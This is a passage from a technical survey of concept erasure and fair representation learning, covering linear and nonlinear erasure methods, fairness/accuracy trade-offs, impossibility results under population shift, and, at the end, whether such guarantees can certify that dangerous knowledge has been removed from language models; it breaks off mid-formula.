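Only the first step uses attribute labels, and they can come from another dataset. But the guarantee depends on how accurately the demonic model predicts the attribute. Leteno and colleagues prove that replacing the true attribute with the predicted one adds an error term proportional to the share of wrong predictions. On Moji, a set of tweets in African American or Standard American English, the model was 88.5% accurate. For two equal groups, the bound allows a parity gap of up to 0.46 at that accuracy, even if the decisions are independent of the predicted attribute.

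The experiments measured a different gap, the difference in true positive rates, which is how much more often the classifier correctly identifies texts of a given class when they come from one group than from the other. On Moji, where the task was to classify tweets as positive or negative, the method reduced this gap from 0.39 to 0.09. On Bios, a set of short biographies with 28 occupations to predict and gender as the protected attribute, the gap fell from 0.15 to 0.11. Accuracy didn't fall on either dataset.

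On Bios, the demonic model identified gender with 99% accuracy using labels for only 1% of the training set, about 2,600 biographies. It reached 98% when trained instead on 8,640 artificial sentences or 2,700 machine-written descriptions of people, and the classifier's gap was still 0.11. Gender is easy to recognise in biographies, so Leteno and colleagues made the transfer harder by deleting gendered words from the descriptions. The model's accuracy on Bios then fell to 75% on average and varied widely between runs, while the classifier's gap rose to 0.13.

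Adding another Wasserstein penalty, which pulled the model's hidden layers for the two datasets together, restored the accuracy to 98% and the gap to 0.11. Halving or doubling the penalty's strength gave a gap of about 0.13. A producer with no gender labels for the biographies could not directly tell which strength worked best.

Leteno and colleagues also trained a probe, which most of the experiments above did not include. The probe is a network with one hidden layer, trained to recover the attribute from the classifier's representation. The table compares their method at β = 1 with two others. One feeds the attribute into the classifier, rebalances the training data and retrains BERT. The other is contrastive training, which rearranges the representations so that members of the same group do not cluster together. Each cell gives the balanced accuracy on the task, the gap in true positive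 rates and the probe's accuracy.

| Method | Moji | Bios |
|---|---|---|
| No fairness penalty | 72.3%, 0.39, 87.9% | 82.3%, 0.15, 98.0% |
| Wasserstein dependency | 75.2%, 0.09, 86.9% | 82.4%, 0.11, 96.5% |
| Attribute as an input | 76.2%, 0.10, 100% | 83.7%, 0.10, 100% |
| Contrastive training | 75.8%, 0.12, 54.2% | 82.1%, 0.16, 76.3% |

A small gap in true positive rates between groups is poor evidence that an encoder has removed a protected attribute. On Moji, the dependency penalty removed most of the gap but lowered the probe's accuracy in predicting the attribute by only one percentage point. The method that uses the attribute as an input had a similarly small gap, and the probe recovered the attribute every time. Contrastive training hid the attribute far better on both datasets, but its gap on Bios was no smaller than with no penalty.

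A stronger penalty hides more of the protected attribute. On Bios, raising the penalty weight β from 1 to 100 reduced the probe's accuracy from about 97% to 78% and lowered task accuracy by about one point. On Moji, the probe's accuracy never fell below 81% at any strength tested, even when task accuracy had dropped from 75% to 68%. The metric itself may be part of the reason, since a probe whose output changes sharply between nearby representations can still tell the groups apart when the Wasserstein distance between them is small.

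## Can attributes be erased from language-model embeddings against nonlinear probes?

Concept erasure edits existing representations, such as the vectors (embeddings) that a language model computes for texts, so that later predictors cannot recover a chosen attribute. Let X be the language model's vector for a text and Z the edited version that the producer releases. The problem has an exact solution for linear predictors. For nonlinear predictors, several methods leave most probes doing little better than guessing, but nobody has proved that a trained eraser removes the attribute.

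### The linear case

Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, prove that the following conditions are equivalent:

- No linear predictor of S from Z has a lower average loss than the best constant guess, for any convex loss.
- Z has the same mean in both groups.
- Every coordinate of Z has zero covariance with S.

This property is called linear guardedness. A loss is convex if the loss at an average score never exceeds the average of the losses, as with squared error and the loss used in logistic regression. The proof has two cases. If the group means are equal, a linear score has the same average m in both groups, and by convexity, always outputting m does at least as well as the score. If the means differ, logistic regression can beat the best constant by adding a small weight in the direction of the difference.

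The IPM over the linear functions w·z with ‖w‖ ≤ 1 is the MMD with a linear kernel. Linear guardedness means that this MMD is 0, so the bound is also 0 for linear scores of any steepness.

LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) reaches this zero with the smallest possible edit. For two groups, its formula reduces to

r(x) = x − δ · [ δᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ) ] / [ δᵀΣ⁻¹δ ],

where μ is the overall mean of X, Σ its covariance matrix and δ the difference between the group means. Up to scale and a constant, the first bracket is the least-squares guess of S from x. LEACE therefore shifts each vector along the line joining the two group means, by an amount that depends on how much the vector looks like group 1 to a linear regression.

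Suppose X has two coordinates with mean 0, variance 1 and correlation 0.6, and the groups' averages differ only in the first. LEACE replaces the first coordinate with its best linear prediction from the second, which is 0.6 times the second. The average squared change is 0.64. Setting the first coordinate to 0 would also equalise the means, but the average squared change would be 1.

Belrose and colleagues tested LEACE on BERT vectors from Bias in Bios, a set of biographies labelled with gender and one of 28 professions. After erasure, logistic regression predicted gender no better than chance, and the accuracy of profession prediction fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%. The gap in true positive rates between men and women fell from 0.198 to 0.084, but rose to 0.158 when the researchers refitted the profession classifier on the erased vectors. Giving men and women equal mean vectors does not guarantee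 equal true positive rates within a profession. Consumers always fit their own classifiers, so 0.158 is the relevant figure for a producer.

The researchers used the same formula to erase part-of-speech information (whether a word is a noun, a verb and so on) at every layer of several language models. They fitted the erasers in order from the first layer, because each edit changes the vectors that later layers receive. The erasure raised the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model's prediction loss from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text, while erasing the same number of random directions left it at 0.69.

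He, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Erasing the Wrong Thing* that even linear erasure makes the group means exactly equal only on the data used to fit the eraser. On new data, when the original signal is strong, the remaining squared difference is roughly proportional to d/n, where d is the number of coordinates and n is the size of the fitting sample. A linear probe trained and tested on the fitting data will score at chance by construction, so the producer can't use that result to judge how well the erasure works for new people.

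### What equal means leave behind

Suppose Z is a single number, equally likely to be −1 or 1 in group 0 and equally likely to be −3 or 3 in group 1. Both means are 0, so LEACE leaves Z unchanged. Yet the rule "output 1 if Z² is above 4 and 0 otherwise" identifies every group correctly.

Some linear decision rules can also distinguish the groups, because linear guardedness equalises only their average scores. The rule "output 1 if z is above 2" selects half of group 1 and none of group 0, which gives it an advantage of 0.5. The sigmoid IPM, which equals the largest parity gap of any linear classifier, is also 0.5 here.

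The attribute can also remain linearly readable among people who share some other label. He and colleagues used LEACE to erase whether a patient had a chest tube from vectors of chest X-rays. Among patients with the same diagnosis, the erased vectors still revealed who had a tube. Without this comparison the erasure looks successful, because an attacker using only the erased vectors did worse than one who guessed from the diagnosis alone.

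### HSIC is a rescaled MMD

Many nonlinear methods measure dependence with HSIC, the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion. It uses one kernel k for representations and another, l, for values of S. Each kernel turns a value into a vector of features, φ(Z) and ψ(S), possibly with infinitely many coordinates. HSIC is the sum of the squared covariances between every coordinate of φ(Z) and every coordinate of ψ(S). The usual estimate from n people is

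HSIC ≈ (1/n²) Σᵢ Σⱼ k̃ᵢⱼ l̃ᵢⱼ,

where k̃ᵢⱼ and l̃ᵢⱼ are the similarities between persons i and j after centring each table of similarities so that its rows and columns average 0. The sum is large when people with similar representations also tend to have similar values of S.

For a binary attribute, this is MMD in another form. Let p be the share of group 1 and take the linear kernel l(s, s′) = s·s′, so that ψ(S) is simply S. Write μ₀ and μ₁ for the groups' averages of φ(Z), and μ = (1 − p)μ₀ + pμ₁ for the overall average. Then

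Cov(φ(Z), S) = E[φ(Z)S] − p·E[φ(Z)] = pμ₁ − pμ = p(1 − p)(μ₁ − μ₀).

The squared length of μ₁ − μ₀ is MMD², so

HSIC = p²(1 − p)² · MMD².

Coding S as two indicator variables, one per group, doubles the result, and using a Gaussian kernel on S also changes only the constant. Every method that penalises HSIC for a binary attribute therefore penalises a squared MMD, and has the same weakness as MMD against steep or rapidly oscillating predictors.

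The formula implies that a hundredfold fall in HSIC is only a tenfold fall in MMD. HSIC also depends on group sizes through the factor p²(1 − p)², which is 0.0625 for equal groups but 0.0023 when group 1 is 5% of the population. With a fixed penalty weight, the training penalty on the same MMD² is therefore about 28 times smaller in the 5% case.

### Why erasing in a kernel space is not enough

One way to extend LEACE is to compute features φ(X) and apply linear erasure to them, but this can leave the attribute recoverable. Earlier methods such as kSAL, a kernel version of a linear eraser, work this way. With the two features φ(x) = (x, x²), the groups in the example with −1 and 1 against −3 and 3 have average features (0, 1) and (0, 9). Linear erasure makes the averages equal by removing the second feature, but it leaves the first unchanged, so an attacker can square the first feature to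 recover the group.

Using a characteristic kernel doesn't fix this. Equal averages of φ(z) imply equal distributions, but after the projection the released vectors are no longer of the form φ(z) for any point z, so a new nonlinear function of them can still reveal a difference. *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti, 2026) notes that the approach would guarantee independence only if the kernel's features were approximately Gaussian, because zero covariance then implies independence.

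Belrose and colleagues cite earlier findings that erasers fitted with one kernel protect poorly against others. They conjecture that no feasible edit can stop every nonlinear adversary without destroying the useful content, unless the producer knows in detail how the data was generated. In the worst case, the attribute could be encrypted in the vectors, and an eraser would have to find it without the key.

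The newer methods instead measure MMD or HSIC on the released Z. With a characteristic kernel, the difficulty is then reaching a population value of exactly 0 and knowing that one has reached it.

### Density matching with a projection

A reversible edit removes no information about an attribute, because an invertible function leaves the total variation distance between the groups unchanged. Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham demonstrate this in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*. New probes distinguished toxic prompts from harmless ones with 86.8% accuracy using final-layer vectors from the language model Qwen2.5-7B. An edit that matched the groups' means and covariances reduced the accuracy to 71.3%, but reversing the edit brought it back to 84.9%.

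Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025), in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, therefore use an orthogonal projection, which keeps r dimensions of the space and discards the rest. Their method, LEOPARD, trains a matrix U with r columns to minimise

MMD²(P₀, P₁) + γ · ‖UᵀU − I‖²,

where P₀ and P₁ are the groups' distributions after the edit. The second term keeps the columns of U perpendicular and of length 1, so that UUᵀ is close to a projection. After training, the method replaces UUᵀ with the nearest exact projection. The fixed length also prevents training from lowering the MMD by shrinking the vectors. The kernel is a sum of five Gaussians of different widths.

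The projection struggled to remove strong linear signals when trained this way. A second version, which first applies a form of LEACE, worked better at every r. On Bias in Bios, small neural networks predicted gender from the original BERT vectors with 99.4% accuracy, compared with 53.5% for always guessing the more common gender. They predicted profession with 80.0% accuracy.

| Dimensions kept | Gender accuracy | Profession accuracy |
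|---|---|---|
| All 768 | 99.4% | 80.0% |
| 150 | 55.9% | 65.5% |
| 50 | 54.1% | 54.1% |

The profession classifiers give reason to doubt that erasure is as close to complete as the last row suggests. Saillenfest and Lemberger also measured how the predicted professions differed between men and women. The absolute differences over the 28 professions added up to 0.29, so the total variation between the two groups' predictions is half that, about 0.145. Someone who guessed gender from the predicted profession alone could therefore reach a balanced accuracy of about 57%. Although the gender probe had the whole vector to work with, it probably missed some of the gender information that remained.

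A projection also can't separate an attribute from other information when they are mixed nonlinearly. On 300-dimensional vectors of tweets in African American or Standard American English, the version that starts with LEACE kept only 15 dimensions, yet race could still be predicted with 57.2% accuracy. With two existing nonlinear methods, the accuracy was only 53.7%, and the tweets' sentiment was also easier to predict from their vectors.

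### Obliviator: two alternating steps

Akbari and colleagues use neural networks as erasers and apply several in sequence. Each round of their method, Obliviator, has two steps:

1. An encoder learns to lower the HSIC between its output and S while keeping the HSIC between its output and the useful information high. "Useful" here means the original vectors, the vectors entering the current round and, if available, the labels of the intended task.
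2. The method searches the kernel's space for functions of the encoder's output that covary most strongly with the same useful information, but have zero covariance with S in the sample. The values of the best functions become the input to the next round.

The second step can be solved directly as an eigenvalue problem. It is meant to make useful information that the first step obscured more prominent, so that the next encoder is less likely to discard it. With a single encoder and no second step, accuracy in predicting gender on Bias in Bios fell at first but then levelled off above chance.

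That simplified version also produced an example of a misleading probe. When the single encoder had four hidden layers, neural-network probes predicted gender no better than chance, but a kernel machine with a very narrow Gaussian kernel reached about 80% accuracy on the same vectors. After the researchers used the second step of Obliviator to reduce the number of dimensions, newly trained network probes also reached about 80%. The original vectors had still contained the information, but in a form that was hard for the networks to learn.

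For this reason, Akbari and colleagues report the highest accuracy that any of three neural-network probes and seven kernel machines achieved. Their full method reduced this accuracy to chance on all their datasets. None of the earlier methods they tested did this on every dataset. They say that a theoretical guarantee of optimal nonlinear erasure remains an open problem. Training estimates HSIC from a sample and can settle on a poor encoder.

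### An autoencoder that receives the attribute

Simai and colleagues replace Obliviator's many terms with two. An encoder turns X into a code Z of 512 numbers, and a decoder reconstructs X from Z and S together. Training minimises

reconstruction error + λ · HSIC(Z, S).

The decoder receives S separately, so Z doesn't have to contain S. A good reconstruction then shows that Z still contains everything else.

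The theory assumes that X = f(U, S), where U stands for all the other content of the text. Different pairs (U, S) must give different X, and U must be independent of S. The theorem then has two further conditions:

- The decoder recovers X exactly from Z and S.
- Z is exactly independent of S.

If all of this holds, Z keeps as much information about X as any deterministic representation that is independent of S can keep. The argument uses mutual information, written I, and entropy H, the average uncertainty about a variable. Since Z is a function of X and is independent of S,

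I(X; Z) = H(X given S) − H(X given Z and S).

Exact reconstruction makes the last term 0, which is the best any representation can do. For example, if U takes four equally likely values and S takes two, X contains 3 bits of information and the ideal code keeps 2 of them.

The theorem proves that the encoder keeps all the information it could. It assumes that Z is independent of S, so it does not prove that the attribute has been erased. A further result shows that if reconstruction error is low, and small errors in X cause only small errors in U, then Z and S together still determine U closely. No corresponding result bounds what a probe can recover when HSIC is small but positive.

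The assumption that U is independent of S also fails in the main experiment, because some professions have far more women than others. Simai and colleagues tested such violations in a simulation with a four-valued attribute and three other variables. They made one of these variables depend increasingly on the attribute. As the dependence grew, the code gradually lost that variable but kept the other two almost perfectly. The probe's accuracy stayed near the 25% expected from guessing throughout. In this simulation, then, violating the assumption led to a loss of useful information but did not make the attribute easier to recover.

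Even exact independence between Z and S would protect S only from someone who sees Z alone. He and colleagues give the smallest counterexample to broader protection. Let S and a task label W be independent fair coin flips, and let Z be 1 when S and W differ and 0 when they match. Z is independent of S, but anyone who knows both Z and W can work out S.

The implementation departs from the theory in two more ways. First, it scales each code to length 1 before computing HSIC, so that the encoder can't lower the penalty by shrinking its output. The penalty therefore doesn't depend on the code's original length, which could reveal the attribute unless the producer also releases the codes at length 1. Second, training replaces the Gaussian kernel with 16,384 random waves to save memory. A loss of exactly 0 in one training step would show only that those waves have equal averages in the two groups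 of that batch.

### Results on Bias in Bios

Simai and colleagues compared their autoencoder with Obliviator on vectors from four language models. They trained new probes with five hidden layers to predict gender and profession, and kept the highest accuracy from three restarts of each gender probe. The table compares the methods at roughly equal gender accuracy. The range for Obliviator covers its versions without and with profession labels, which the autoencoder never uses.

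| Language model | Gender accuracy | Profession accuracy, autoencoder | Profession accuracy, Obliviator |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 56% | 74% | 56% to 61% |
| GPT-2 | 58% | 70% | 56% to 65% |
| DeepSeek | 57% | 76% | 50% to 70% |
| LLaMA | 63% | 81% | 66% to 74% |

The researchers attribute the advantage to differences in how the methods preserve information. Obliviator rewards a high HSIC between Z and X, but HSIC depends on the kernel and on the scale of Z, so a high value doesn't reliably indicate that information has been preserved. Reconstruction error doesn't have this problem. The figures somewhat overstate how well every method performs, because each comes from the best of five training runs, chosen by the difference between task accuracy and leakage.

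About 53.7% of the biographies describe men, so always guessing "man" is right 53.7% of the time. Accuracy on BERT is close to that baseline, while the 63% on LLaMA is about nine points above it. A probe reaches 63% accuracy with the smallest possible advantage when it is right about every man and about a share a of the women, where 0.537 + 0.463a = 0.63. This gives a = 0.20, so no valid certificate for those LLaMA codes could have a bound below about 0.20. The same calculation gives 0.05 for BERT.

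Other kinds of probe gave similar results for BERT. A kernel machine predicted gender with 54.3% accuracy, and a nearest-neighbour classifier, which copies the labels of the most similar codes, with 56.8%. The choice of probe mattered more on a set of tweets with equal numbers in African American and Standard American English. A four-layer network predicted the dialect with 52.9% accuracy, while the nearest-neighbour classifier, the simplest of the three probes, reached 57.3%. Because the groups are equal in size, these accuracies correspond to advantages of about 0.06 and 0.15.

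### Testing for independence directly

Simai and colleagues also tested, without a probe, whether Z and S were independent in held-out data. They computed HSIC with the exact kernel and compared it with its values after shuffling the labels 500 times. They ran the test at the 5% significance level on 20 separate samples of each size. They tested two sets of tweets, one labelled by whether the tweet mentions another user and the other by sentiment, but not Bias in Bios.

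| Data | Representation | 1,000 tweets | 2,000 tweets | 5,000 tweets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions | Original BERT vectors | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Mentions | Autoencoder | 0 of 20 | 4 of 20 | 13 of 20 |
| Sentiment | Original BERT vectors | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Sentiment | Autoencoder | 0 of 20 | 4 of 20 | 10 of 20 |

Each cell gives the number of samples in which the test rejected independence. With 1,000 tweets the autoencoder's codes passed every time, but with 5,000 they failed in at least half the samples. The codes therefore did not meet the theorem's condition on either dataset, and a producer who tested only 1,000 tweets would not have noticed.

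The remaining dependence, measured by HSIC, was smaller than in the original vectors by a factor of at least 84 on the mention data and at least 67 on the sentiment data. HSIC is proportional to MMD² for a binary attribute, so the MMD fell by factors of at least about nine and eight, respectively.

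## What does removal cost, and which guarantees are impossible?

The erasers in the last section made professions harder to predict while hiding gender. Better training could recover some of that loss, but the rest is unavoidable whenever the label a consumer wants to predict is more common in one group than the other.

### The price of parity

Let Y be a yes/no label, such as whether someone repays a loan. Write p₀ and p₁ for the base rates, the shares of the two groups with Y = 1, and q₀ and q₁ for the shares to which a predictor gives the output 1. The predictor's error rate in group 0, e₀, is at least |p₀ − q₀|, because each mistake changes the number of 1s by only one. The same holds for e₁ in group 1. Going from p₀ to p₁ by way of q₀ and q₁ gives

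|p₀ − p₁| ≤ |p₀ − q₀| + |q₀ − q₁| + |q₁ − p₁| ≤ e₀ + parity gap + e₁,

and therefore

e₀ + e₁ ≥ |p₀ − p₁| − parity gap.

Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, show that every method of learning fair representations faces a trade-off between parity and accuracy. In the Adult data, about 30% of men and 11% of women earn more than $50,000, so a predictor with a parity gap of 0.02 must have error rates for men and women that add up to at least 0.19 − 0.02 = 0.17.

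An encoder that outputs a single bit can meet this bound exactly. Suppose it outputs 1 for every high earner and for low-earning women amounting to 17% of all women. The bit is then 1 for 30% of men and 28% of women, and a predictor that copies it is wrong about 17% of women and no men. Another encoder could output 1 for every high-earning woman but only for high-earning men amounting to 13% of all men. The predictor is then wrong about 17% of men and no women. Men make up about two thirds of the data, so the overall error is 5.6% with the first encoder and 11.4% with the second. A producer who minimises overall error will therefore tend to place the errors on the smaller group.

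The bound can also check a certificate. If a consumer predicts income from Z with error rates that add up to 0.05, the parity gap must be at least 0.14. The total variation between the groups is then also at least 0.14, so any certificate below that value is wrong.

### Bounds from information theory

Zhao and colleagues derive a similar trade-off from the Jensen–Shannon divergence D. For a yes/no label, D is the entropy at the average of the two base rates minus the average of the two groups' entropies. It runs from 0 to 1 when measured in bits. If A is the largest advantage of any predictor of S, they prove that

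e₀ + e₁ ≥ D/3 − A,

and, when A is at most D,

e₀ + e₁ ≥ ½ (√D − √A)².

Both results assume that the task predictor sees only Z and that A is a maximum over all yes/no predictors. They are weaker than the simple bound because D never exceeds the difference in base rates. For example, D is only 0.041 for base rates of 0.30 and 0.11. With A = 0.02, the first formula gives a negative number and the second gives 0.002, while the simple bound gives 0.17.

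Another of their theorems puts a floor under an attacker's errors. Let H be the uncertainty about S, in bits, that remains after seeing Z. Any attacker who knows nothing about S beyond what Z reveals is wrong with probability at least

H / (2 log₂(6/H)).

If Z is independent of S and the groups are the same size, H is 1 and every attacker is wrong half the time, but the formula guarantees only an error rate of at least 19%. In their experiments, Zhao and colleagues replaced H with the loss of a trained adversary. That loss can only overstate H, so the resulting lower bound on the error rate may be too high.

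Zhang, Noorbakhsh and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Robust and Privacy-Preserving Representations via Information Theory*, assume that every representation lies within distance R of the origin and that the task predictor has Lipschitz constant at most C. Their bound is

error ≥ |p₀ − p₁| − 2RC · A.

The paper states this for the overall error, but the proof supports it only for the sum e₀ + e₁. The one-bit encoder with an overall error of 5.6% is a counterexample to the printed version. If its two outputs lie at −R and R, then 2RC = 1 and the formula gives a minimum error of 17%. The Lipschitz condition never makes the result stronger than the simple bound, because a yes/no predictor that gives both answers must change by 1 over a distance of at most 2R, which makes 2RC at least 1.

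Zhang and colleagues also measured how removal affects task accuracy. On a loan dataset, a strong privacy penalty reduced accuracy in guessing race from 92% to 71%, one point above guessing without Z, while accuracy on the loan task fell from 74% to 66%. On face photographs, accuracy in guessing gender fell from 81% to 57% and task accuracy from 91% to 81%. These comparisons don't isolate the effect of the privacy penalty, because the encoders were also trained to resist adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to cause errors, and the weight on that goal changed between runs.

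### When the population shifts

Lechner, Ben-David and colleagues (2021) prove in *Impossibility results for fair representations* that a producer cannot issue one certificate of demographic parity that holds for every population on which consumers might use a representation, unless the encoder gives everyone the same output.

A population with two codes, u and v, shows why. A lender approves everyone with code v, and each group has 1,000 applicants.

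| Population | Group 0 (u, v) | Group 1 (u, v) | Parity gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| The one the producer certified | 500, 500 | 500, 500 | 0 |
| A second branch | 550, 450 | 450, 550 | 0.1 |
| A third branch | 1,000, 0 | 0, 1,000 | 1 |

The encoder and the lender's rule are the same in every row. The proof constructs the last row for any rule that gives both answers. Under such a rule, some people in one group must get one answer and some people in the other group must get the opposite answer. A population made up of only those people, half from each group, has a parity gap of 1.

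The theorem covers deterministic encoders, but adding noise helps little. Suppose a noisy encoder kept the parity gap below ε in every population. This includes a population with just one person from each group, so the total variation distance between those two people's output distributions is at most ε. Any two people in the same group are each within ε of the same person in the other group, so they are within 2ε of each other. No predictor using the encoder's output could then separate any two sets of people with an advantage above 2ε. For ε = 0.05, the best balanced accuracy on every task, including legitimate ones, would be at most 55%.

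Smaller shifts weaken the guarantee less. If the distribution of Z in each group shifts by a total variation of at most 0.05, the total variation between the groups grows by at most 0.1, as it does at the second branch. Without a limit on the shift, the certificate gives no protection.

Lechner and colleagues argue that shifts are normal, since applicants differ between universities, bank branches and years. The guarantee fails when different kinds of people apply, but group sizes don't affect the parity gap. One of their illustrations is therefore misleading. They contrast a training set with groups of 10,000 and 20,000 people with a branch that has 80 and 37 applicants, and say that the producer would need to know the branch's ratio.

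### Equalised odds fails even with a fixed population

A perfect predictor violates demographic parity whenever the base rates differ between groups. Equalised odds avoids this by comparing people with the same label. It requires equal true positive rates and equal false positive rates across groups. For example, qualified applicants must have the same chance of approval in both groups, and unqualified applicants must too. *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations* (2019) points out that accuracy parity, which requires equal error rates, also permits a perfect predictor.

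The guarantee now depends on the label, which the producer may not know. In the certified population from the table, Z is independent of S. If the qualified applicants are those with code v, the rule "approve v" makes no errors in either group. But the lender might offer a different product, for which the qualified applicants have code u in group 0 and code v in group 1. The same rule still makes no errors in group 1, but in group 0 it approves every unqualified applicant and rejects every qualified one. This is the largest possible violation of equalised odds, even though the people, their codes and the parity gap of zero have not changed.

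Lechner and colleagues also consider a producer who knows both tasks in advance. The representation must allow perfect predictions on each task and make every predictor that uses it satisfy equalised odds for both. No such representation exists if the groups' base rates differ on at least one task. The perfect predictor for one task can also be used as a predictor for the other, so each label must satisfy equalised odds with respect to the other. The four combinations of labels must then occur in the same proportions in both groups, which would make the base rates equal on both tasks.

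The paper omits an exception to the theorem. If the tasks are exact opposites, such as predicting repayment and predicting default, a representation consisting of only the label meets all the requirements at any base rates. The same representation also works for a single known task.

Predictive rate parity also cannot be guaranteed, for a simpler reason. It requires that the same share of approved applicants be qualified in each group. Whatever the representation, a lender can approve everybody, and those shares then equal the groups' base rates, which may differ.

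### What a predictable label adds

Shen and colleagues (2021), in *Fair Representation*, obtain a positive result by fixing the population and assuming Z predicts the label well. They call a representation α-fair if the total variation between the two groups is at most α, and β-discriminative if the total variation between people with Y = 0 and people with Y = 1 is at least 1 − β. The second condition means the best predictor of Y has a balanced accuracy of at least 1 − β/2.

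If Z determines the label completely, two people with the same code have the same label whatever their group. This rules out the lender's second product, where code v meant "qualified" in one group and "unqualified" in the other. Shen and colleagues prove that seven fairness measures, including the parity gap, the equalised-odds gap and several measures of calibration, are each at most

c · max(α, β),

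where c depends on the measure, the base rates and the group sizes. The bound holds for every predictor that uses Z, even an inaccurate one.

They compute the exact worst case instead of relying on c. For equalised odds, eight codes are enough, one for each combination of three binary properties: whether the predictor outputs 1, which group is more likely to produce the code, and which label is more likely to produce it. Finding the largest possible gap is then a linear program with 32 unknowns, which a computer solves almost instantly. The calculation still requires the base rates, so a producer can't do it for a task that nobody has specified yet.

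The two conditions conflict when base rates differ. With Δ for the difference in base rates, π for the share of group 1 and m for the overall share with Y = 1, the paper's trade-off simplifies to

β ≥ π(1 − π) · Δ(Δ − α) / (m(1 − m)).

For the Adult figures and α = 0.02, β is at least 0.04, so no predictor of income can exceed 98% balanced accuracy. The one-bit encoder that misclassifies 17% of women reaches 96%.

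In an experiment on Adult, Shen and colleagues trained an encoder with an MMD penalty and no income labels. A seven-layer network's balanced accuracy in predicting gender fell from 84.6% to 57.3%, and all but one of the fairness measures improved for a new income classifier. They concede that some of the computed guarantees, such as the one for true positive rates, are too loose to be very useful. The computed guarantees are also not certificates, because α comes from a trained adversary. The estimate of β is conservative, since a better income classifier could only lower it.

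The result guarantees little for tasks that Z predicts poorly. Shen and colleagues reply that nobody is likely to deploy an inaccurate predictor. This assumes that consumers will behave a certain way, and an adversarial vendor has no reason to do so.

### A kernel measure of equalised odds

A producer who knows the label can try to penalise violations of equalised odds directly. *Kernel-based Equalized Odds* (Ni and Huo, 2025) reweights group 1 so that its label shares match group 0's, then computes the MMD between the groups. With men as group 0 in the Adult data, each high-earning woman gets a weight of about 2.7 and each other woman about 0.8. If Z is the income label, this reweighted MMD is 0, even though the ordinary parity gap is 0.19.

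This explains why a producer usually can't have both kinds of fairness. The reweighting moves group 1's mean embedding by the difference in base rates times the distance between the mean embeddings of its high and low earners. If the new measure is 0, the ordinary MMD between the groups equals that product, so it can be 0 only if the base rates are equal or the high and low earners in group 1 have the same mean embedding under the kernel.

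When the label is independent of S, minimising Ni and Huo's measure does not guarantee equalised odds, although they say it enforces both equalised odds and demographic parity. In the lender's second product, half of each group is qualified, so no reweighting takes place, and both groups have code u half the time. The measure is therefore 0, but equalised odds fails completely because the difference between the groups among qualified applicants cancels the difference among unqualified applicants. Computing the MMD separately for each label and taking the larger value would detect this failure.

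The paper also proves an error bound that holds for all encoders in a class at once, so it still applies to an encoder chosen using the same data. The error in the squared measure shrinks as n^(−1/2), but the paper gives no numerical constants for neural networks and reports no experiments.

### Is removal futile?

Jones, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2024) argue in *Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks* that hiding a sensitive attribute can't improve accuracy when the training and test data come from the same distribution. They divide the input into features caused by the condition to be diagnosed and features caused by the sensitive attribute. In a photograph of a skin lesion, these might be the lesion and the colour of the surrounding skin.

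If skin colour adds nothing to the diagnosis once the lesion is known, an ordinary model will ignore it, and there is nothing to remove. Otherwise, removing it discards useful information. Removal can therefore change the representation without harming accuracy only if skin colour helps in the training data but not in the test data. This could happen if doctors labelled the training images by different standards for different groups and the hospital later corrected the practice.

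The argument assumes unlimited data and a model that learns exactly the relevant features. With a small sample, a model might learn a meaningless correlation with skin colour, and removing the attribute could then help by chance or by reducing overfitting. However, Jones and colleagues cite several benchmark studies in which fair-representation methods consistently did worse than ordinary training or other ways of reducing bias.

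This result matters for a hospital that builds one diagnostic model and wants it to be as accurate as possible for every group. It doesn't address the case Shen and colleagues describe, in which a company sells personal data to buyers it doesn't know or trust. That company accepts a loss of accuracy in return for a guarantee about the predictors those buyers build. *Provably Fair Representations* (2017) proves such a guarantee by bounding the parity gap of any decision procedure that uses the representation. Jones and colleagues distinguish the goal of equal outcomes from that of accuracy, and their theorem concerns only accuracy.

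The reply has a weakness, since strangers also apply the encoder to their own populations. A data seller can promise that no buyer will find a large parity gap among the people in the file, but that promise doesn't cover a buyer who runs the same encoder on new applicants.

### What expires when the population changes

Whether a guarantee still holds depends on what has changed. The table applies when the bound covers every predictor and, for equalised odds, when the producer knew the task's labels.

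| What changes | Bound on the parity gap | Bound on the equalised-odds gap |
|---|---|---|
| Only the sizes of the groups | Still holds | Still holds |
| Only the label to predict | Still holds | Expires |
| Only the base rates, with Z distributed as before for each combination of group and label | Expires | Still holds |
| The kinds of people within each group | Expires | Expires |

When the population changes, a bound and its confidence level no longer apply, because both describe a sample from the old population. The encoder and the method of proof remain usable. With Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ, every advantage is still at most 0.4 · W/σ, but the producer has to measure the Wasserstein distance W again. With FARE, the producer can likewise keep the decision tree and recompute the bound for each cell. Both repairs need a new sample with known values of S, which a consumer in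 a new setting may not have or be allowed to collect.

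## Does the guarantee carry over from an attribute to dangerous knowledge?

The inequalities in the earlier sections hold for any variable S, so a developer could try to use them to certify that a language model no longer contains dangerous knowledge, such as how to make a biological weapon. It is hard to choose an S for which a small distance means that the knowledge is gone. The best candidate is the correct answer to a question, but this choice gives a useful guarantee only if outsiders cannot retrain the encoder and the predictors start without knowledge of the subject.

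### Topic or answer?

The simplest way to apply the guarantee to dangerous knowledge is to let S be the topic, with S = 1 for texts about weapons and S = 0 for ordinary texts. A small distance between the two groups' representations then makes the topic hard to infer, but the representations can still reveal the answers. Suppose an encoder reads four-option questions, half of them about weapons, and outputs only the letter of the correct option. If each letter is equally common in both halves, the total variation distance between the two groups is 0, even though Z contains the correct answer to every question.

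Some unlearning methods instead push the vectors for different topics apart. RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning) shifts a model's internal vectors for dangerous texts and tries to leave those for other texts unchanged. This makes the dangerous topic easier to detect, because a predictor can use the shift to identify it.

Goel, Ritter and Gurevych (2026), in *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition*, use a label of this kind. It records whether a text belongs to the forget set, the material that the model should forget. They treat a linear probe's success at predicting the label as a sign of leftover knowledge. But a model that never read the material might also separate texts on one subject from texts on another. The paper's formal support is a version of Fano's inequality,

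error rate ≥ (H(S) − I(S; Z) − log 2) / log 2,

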